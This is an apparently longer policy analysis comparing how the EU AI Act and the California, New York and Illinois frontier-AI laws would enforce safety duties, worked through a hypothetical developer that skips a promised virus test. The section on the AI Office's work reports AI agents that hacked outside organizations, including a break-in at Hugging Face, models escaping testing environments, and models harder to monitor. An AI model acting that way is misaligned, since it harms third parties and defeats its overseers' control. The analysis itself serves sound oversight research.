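The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover it could lose. A start-up with €30 million in turnover could in theory be fined half of that, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

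The same cap applies to all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 has no such tier. He may have had Article 99 in mind, which sets those figures for companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems. A lower maximum for obstruction would weaken deterrence, because a provider hiding a serious breach could save money by refusing to cooperate.

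The large company in the first example could face a much larger fine than under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine developers for negligence, so it could penalize one that sincerely relied on a careless test, while SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect that developer.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a law firm's guide, notes that these criteria are less detailed than those for companies that provide or use AI systems, which makes fines harder to predict. It is therefore hard to estimate from the cap what a first offender would pay.

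### The provider's defense

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages, plus supporting annexes. Three weeks is short for a dispute over how to test a frontier model, but the Commission can set a longer deadline or grant an extension.

The provider can then also see the Commission's file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can normally read the documents on the file without redactions, but they may not pass the contents on to their client. If a case rests on a competitor's complaint, the developer's outside experts could therefore check the evidence without the developer learning the competitor's secrets. Neither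 the provider nor its experts can see the Commission's internal papers or its correspondence with the AI Board and the scientific panel.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If an infringement ended in September 2026, the Commission would normally have until September 2031 to fine the company. A request sent in 2030 would extend the deadline to 2035, but it could not go beyond September 2036 unless a court case had suspended the period.

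The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act shortly before the Office's powers began, left most of this unchanged. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, and the consolidated text of Article 101 shows no changes from it. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

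The original Act let the Office supervise an AI system, meaning a product built from a model, if the system's provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made that authority exclusive and added systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office now supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, while national authorities supervise a chatbot that a Dutch start-up builds on an OpenAI model.

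The Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 75a, a later addition to the Act, lets it inspect the premises of a system's provider and interview people there. Its officials could therefore visit OpenAI to check whether ChatGPT tells users they are talking to a machine, but Articles 91 to 93 do not let them visit to check whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. It is unclear how far the Office could use what it learned on such a visit in a case about the model.

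This seems the wrong way round if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. Inspectors who could question engineers about a model's test results might discover that a company had ignored its own framework, which model evaluations and document requests don't reliably reveal. The Omnibus also gives the Office more to do. Before it passed, Christoph wrote that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models was small and that the extra responsibilities would make the problem worse. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

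### What the Office has done since August

The Office prepared for its new role by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who specializes in verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says he will support the Office's model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

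Mondaq describes two sets of questions:

- **Safety and security.** The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure them, how they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.
- **Copyright and training data.** The Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in its informal dialogues.

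The requests' title, "Simple request for information", could have misled providers into thinking a reply was optional. When the Office sends a simple request about an AI system, the company does not have to answer, and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies that received the safety questions replied.

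On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, says the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August questions covered the same topics, so the investigation may have consisted mostly of requests the Office had already sent.

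The Office followed up with specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon three days later. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

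Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents to the Office but that it still lacked a complete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She added that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that formal investigations were possible. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures or a fine against any model provider.

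### Two weak points in a case over the incidents

The Office might struggle to impose a penalty based on these answers. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover a model still in testing, even if the model has already broken into another company's servers.

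The exclusion cannot remove every duty that applies before release, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a training run will cross the compute threshold. In its regulation on interim measures, the Commission also assumes that it can sometimes act before a model reaches the market. The exclusion would not apply if the escaped agents used a model that was already on the market. But a developer whose unreleased model caused the damage would have a serious defense, and outsiders know least about what a model can do before its release.

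The other weak point is outside testing. Only the Code of Practice, not the Act, obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, so the Office could not hold a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, to that duty. Virkkunen incorrectly told the reporters in Lisbon that the Act imposes it.

### Whether the Office is using enough of its power

In November, three AI policy groups, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarizes. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims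 about matters such as compute use and test results.

The Office's record looks less timid if its dialogues with providers are counted. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's "first tool of choice", and says the Office has used them since August 2025 to improve how companies assess and mitigate risks. The Office planned to continue and perhaps intensify the dialogues, and to use its formal powers where they were not sufficient. The August requests on training data fit this policy, since they went to companies that had stayed out of the dialogues.

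Starting with conversations takes fewer staff than opening a formal case, and an engineer may speak more openly about a weak safeguard outside a proceeding that could end in a fine. Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on behalf of providers, described its approach before August as very cooperative. But the dialogues are confidential, and the Office has not published examples of what companies changed because of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed many problems or few.

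Four months is also a short time in EU enforcement. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect in 2023, but none of the early cases under that act led to a fine in the first year. It would be unfair to expect a fine from the AI Office by now, but it could have opened a proceeding or carried out a first evaluation.

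The criticism is strongest on the incidents. The Office sent its specific questions to OpenAI almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face and about a month after California's attorney general subpoenaed the company. It was not limited to questions, since Article 92 lets it test a model to investigate a systemic risk without first exhausting its requests for information. Questions are also poorly suited to this problem. If companies do not always know what their agents are doing, as Virkkunen said, they cannot always tell the Office, but testers with the same access as a company's engineers might find out.

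The Office may lack the staff to evaluate models. A serious evaluation needs experts who can work with a frontier model's weights, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own staff. The Commission could begin with the scientific panel, whose members it can appoint as evaluators without a call for applicants. Until the Office tests a model, providers will have little evidence of how well it can check their answers.

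## One developer under each law

To see how these laws differ, suppose one developer, Acme, breaks the same promise under each of them. Acme had $10 billion in revenue last year and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, on compute that cost $200 million. In its published framework, Acme promises that before every release its staff will test whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Acme falls behind schedule, releases the model on 1 March 2028 without running the test, and says nothing about it.

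Acme is above every threshold in the five laws. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Governor Newsom signed SB 1047 in 2024, and the state kept the bill's original thresholds.
- The other four laws still read as they do now, and Congress has not overridden the state ones.
- Acme offers the model in all three states and in the EU. New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws stop at the border.
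- Acme has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the model is a new flagship that does not qualify for the Code's exceptions.
- This is Acme's first violation, a few employees know about it, and nobody has come to harm.

The date matters because the Illinois framework and audit duties begin in 2028. If Acme had released the model in March 2027, it could have broken its promise without breaching the Illinois framework duty. Lawyers disagree about which other Illinois duties would have applied by then. Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, with only certain duties delayed, while the National Law Review also lists transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins is probably right, because the Illinois General Assembly delayed only the framework and the audit until 2028.

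### SB 1047: an easy finding and no fine

A developer that skipped the test would have violated SB 1047 on the day of release. The California Legislature's enrolled text would have required developers to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written" and to make senior staff responsible for this.

The auditor would have found the omission by asking for the records of the virus test, without having to judge whether Acme had been careful enough. If the auditor worked every autumn and reported in mid-December, the finding would have come nine and a half months after the release. The officer's yearly statement of compliance or a report from an employee could have revealed the omission sooner.

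The attorney general might also have argued that the omission was a safety incident, which Acme should have reported within 72 hours. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of "administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Acme would have replied that nobody had demonstrated any increase, but that was mainly because Acme had not run the test.

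If the model had caused no harm, the attorney general would have had to prove an imminent threat to obtain a civil penalty. That would have required evidence that the model helped people grow viruses, which Acme had never gathered. The state could have hired biologists to test the public version. Otherwise, it could only have sought a declaration or an order to run the test, which a judge might have refused.

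### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: a gap on a web page

Under SB 53, a reader could notice the omission on 1 March by comparing Acme's transparency report with its framework. Acme promised a virus test in the framework, but the report would contain no result for it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires Acme to summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but does not expressly require it to list the ones it skipped.

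That reader could not tell whether Acme had skipped the test or left it out of a short summary. If Acme had redacted the result for security reasons, it would have had to say so, as far as those reasons allowed, so the lack of a note would be another clue. The Midas Project got about this far with OpenAI's documents in February 2026 and could not get further without access to the company.

An employee on Acme's safety team could settle the question by telling the attorney general, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. The attorney general could then use his general powers to subpoena the test records, as he did with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. This might take weeks or months. If no one noticed or reported the gap, the state might never find out.

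An official in New York's office who spotted the gap could call Acme's registered contact and ask whether the company had run the test, but Acme would not have to answer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that employees who know whether it did have less protection in New York than in California.

Either state could seek up to $1 million, though Acme would probably pay less for a first omission that hurt nobody.

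### Illinois: the auditor returns

In Illinois, Acme's auditor would ask for the same records and find the same gap as the auditor under SB 1047. The report would have to describe the deviation and Acme's reason for it. On the same autumn schedule, Acme would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy by mid-January 2029, ten and a half months after the release.

It could take much longer, because the Act requires an audit every year but doesn't set the month or the period the audit covers. Suppose Acme's 2028 audit ended in February, just before the release. If "annually" means once per calendar year, the next audit might not start until December 2029, 21 months after the model went on sale.

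Acme might also try to redact the finding on public safety grounds. It could plausibly claim that announcing an untested model would invite people to misuse it. Officials would then know only that something was missing and, in general terms, why.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which the other two states don't require. A watchdog group could write a program that compares every developer's releases and flags any test that appears in one report but is missing from the next. Staff can report violations through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline as well as to the emergency management agency.

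The maximum penalty is again $1 million for a first violation.

### The EU: a report that the AI Office already has

As a signatory of the Code of Practice, Acme would normally have to send the AI Office a model report by release day. The report must cover biological risks and may be redacted only for national security. Acme would therefore either disclose that there had been no virus test or leave a gap in a report that the Office holds. The Office could notice the missing test on 1 March, but only if someone with the right expertise read the report that soon.

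Before the Office's powers began, Christoph suggested that it could routinely send requests to every signatory, to find gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office might then ask Acme about its biological tests within months, even if nobody suspected a problem. If Acme had not signed the Code, the Office would have no such report and would depend on its own requests or a tip.

The Office could then demand the test logs and, if the logs were not enough, have its own experts run the virus test on a version without safeguards. Acme could face a fine and a request to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

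### What the omission could cost

The cap on the EU fine would be 3% × $10 billion = $300 million. It is lower than those under two other EU laws, as Christoph notes, since the Digital Services Act allows 6 percent of turnover and the data protection law 4 percent. Acme earns about $1.14 million an hour ($10 billion ÷ 8,760 hours), so a few hours' revenue would cover all three state penalties:

| | Maximum for a first violation | Time Acme takes to earn it |
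|---|---|---|
| Each state | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| All three states | $3 million | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| EU | $300 million | 11 days |

The Commission has not yet fined any model provider, so the EU cap is a poor guide to what Acme would actually pay.

Under the state laws, lying would cost Acme more than silence. Suppose a journalist asks about the virus test and Acme says it completed every promised test. California could seek $1 million for the broken framework and $1 million for the false statement. If courts in New York and Illinois treated the statement as a later violation, each state could seek $1 million for the broken framework and $3 million for the statement. The total would be $10 million, instead of $3 million for the broken framework alone. The larger penalty discourages lying, but it also gives Acme's lawyers a reason to advise it to say as little as the laws allow.

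Repeated violations could bring larger penalties. If Acme released a substantially modified version every month for a year without the test, and courts counted each release separately, the maximum would be $12 million in California and $34 million ($1 million + 11 × $3 million) in each of the other two. The total would be $80 million, or 0.8 percent of Acme's revenue. The three penalty clauses do not explain how to count violations, so Acme would argue that the twelve releases were a single violation.

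Suppose a man uses the model in September 2028 to grow a virus, and 60 people become seriously ill. SB 1047 would now have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million (10% of $200 million), as well as damages. The attorney general would have had to show that the violation caused the harm, for example that the test would have revealed the danger and led Acme to add safeguards.

Acme's penalty for breaking its framework would still be capped at $1 million in each of the three states, though a court would be more likely to impose the full amount. Acme would also have to report the incident to all three states. If there were only 40 victims, it probably would not have to, because that is below the states' threshold for catastrophic risk. Victims could sue under ordinary law, since all three statutes preserve other remedies, and they could use Acme's published promise as evidence. The EU fine would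 still be capped at $300 million, but the Commission would have to consider the gravity of the infringement.

### If the framework never promised the test

Now suppose Acme's framework describes tests for cyberattacks and loss of control, which Acme runs, but doesn't mention a virus test. The public gets the same model, still untested for biological risks.

SB 1047's auditor could still have objected. The bill required the protocol to include a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of critical harm listed biological weapons first. The auditor could also have pointed to rivals' protocols that included such a test. Acme might have argued that its model only gave information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which the bill excluded from critical harm, but this would have been hard to show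 without a test. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order but could not have obtained a fine without harm or an imminent threat.

Officials in the three states would have much weaker grounds for objecting. A framework must describe a company's approach to assessing capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, a term that includes expert-level help with biological weapons. An attorney general could argue that a framework with nothing on biology does not comply. Acme could remove that argument by adding one sentence, such as "We assess biological risk by reviewing the scientific literature." The Illinois auditor would then check that the staff had reviewed the literature and would report full compliance.

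New York's officials are in a slightly better position. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, so one sentence might not be enough. The office might be able to use its rulemaking power to make Acme publish which biological tests it runs, but probably not to make Acme run one.

Acme could still get into trouble in all three states by claiming that its model posed little biological risk. A staff analysis published by the California Legislature lists the good-faith exemption among the changes that narrowed SB 53, but the exemption might not protect Acme, because an attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to make the claim without a test. This risk would not arise if Acme made no claim.

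In the EU, the missing promise would change very little, because the Act requires Acme to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. The Code also names biological weapons as a risk that signatories must assess for every model. The AI Office could still demand the same logs, run the same test and seek the same fine.

Under the three state laws, Acme risks a penalty of up to $3 million if it promises the test and skips it, but probably risks nothing if it never promises the test. Defenders of the state approach can reply that the science is too unsettled for anyone to decide which tests developers should have to run. Biological weapons are the easy case because the statutes name them. If no statute or competitor's protocol mentioned a danger, SB 1047's auditor would also have had little to compare Acme with.

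### The five laws side by side

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Auditor hired by Acme, yearly | Readers and staff | Readers, staff and the state office | Auditor hired by Acme, yearly; readers and staff | AI Office and experts it appoints; outside evaluators under the Code |
| What they may see | Auditor: unredacted materials the audit requires | Readers: framework and transparency report | Readers: the same; the office also gets summaries of internal risks | Auditor: unredacted materials the audit requires | AI Office: documents, test logs and the model itself |
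| Standard | Reasonable care, and Acme's protocol | Acme's framework | Acme's framework | Acme's framework | State-of-the-art evaluation and mitigation of systemic risks |
| Who receives the result | The public, redacted; attorney general, in full on request | No one in particular | No one in particular | The public and officials, redacted | The Commission |
| Likely discovery of the skipped test | 9½ months, or sooner through the officer's statement or staff | Day one, if a reader notices; possibly never | Day one, if a reader notices; possibly never | 9½ months, up to 21 or more | Day one, if an official reads the report |
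| Consequence without harm | Possible court order, no fine | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $300 million, and orders to fix or withdraw the model |
| Consequence if 60 people fall ill | Up to $20 million, plus damages | Up to $1 million, plus suits under other laws | Up to $1 million, plus suits under other laws | Up to $1 million, plus suits under other laws | Up to $300 million, and the same orders |
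| If Acme never promised the test | Auditor can object; no fine without harm | Almost no objection | Little objection, unless the office writes new rules | Almost no objection | AI Office can object and the Commission can fine |

### What legislators exchanged

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed, would have given the state a board with a say over audit rules and put an auditor inside every large developer. SB 53, which Anthropic supported and legislators passed a year later, has neither, so if Acme stays silent, the state depends on readers and employees to find the omission. But legislators also dropped the condition that made SB 1047's penalties depend on harm. As a result, SB 53 allows a $1 million fine if Acme skips its virus test, while SB 1047 would have allowed none.

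This exchange makes some sense. A company can easily tell whether it has kept a specific promise, so it is fair to fine it for a breach before anyone gets hurt. A fine for failing to take reasonable care is harder to justify when nobody has been hurt and experts disagree about what care requires. The EU's legislators accepted that difficulty and left the judgment to officials, who can test the model before deciding.

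Illinois brought back auditors in 2026, but gave them a narrower task than they would have had under SB 1047. They are just as useful when a company breaks a specific promise, because looking for a missing record takes the same access and skill under either law. The Illinois audit therefore becomes more valuable as companies' frameworks become more specific, but the Act's only pressure on companies to be more specific is publicity.

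All three state laws also depend on the state's attorney general for enforcement, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. An auditor's finding or a reader's complaint would lead to a penalty only if the attorney general had the staff and interest to pursue a case worth at most $1 million.

### One template or a patchwork

Published comparisons of the state laws come mostly from law firms, and they disagree about how similar the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the Illinois law as further evidence of "a common state-level regulatory model". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as adding to "an emerging patchwork".

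Davis Wright Tremaine is right about most of what Acme has to write. The three laws share thresholds, ten framework topics and a definition of catastrophic risk, so Acme could satisfy them with nearly the same framework and transparency report. Cooley similarly advised that companies could use a harmonized compliance program for California and New York if they watched the differences in deadlines, penalties and ownership disclosures.

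Morrison Foerster goes further and calls the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require "identical". This is nearly true of the reports, but it overlooks New York's requirement that the frameworks be detailed, which might decide whether Acme's single sentence on biology was enough.

"Patchwork" describes the laws' enforcement better. Latham & Watkins write that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", and in Acme's case it is the biggest difference among the three states. If Acme published the same documents in all three and skipped the same test, an auditor would ask for its records only in Illinois.
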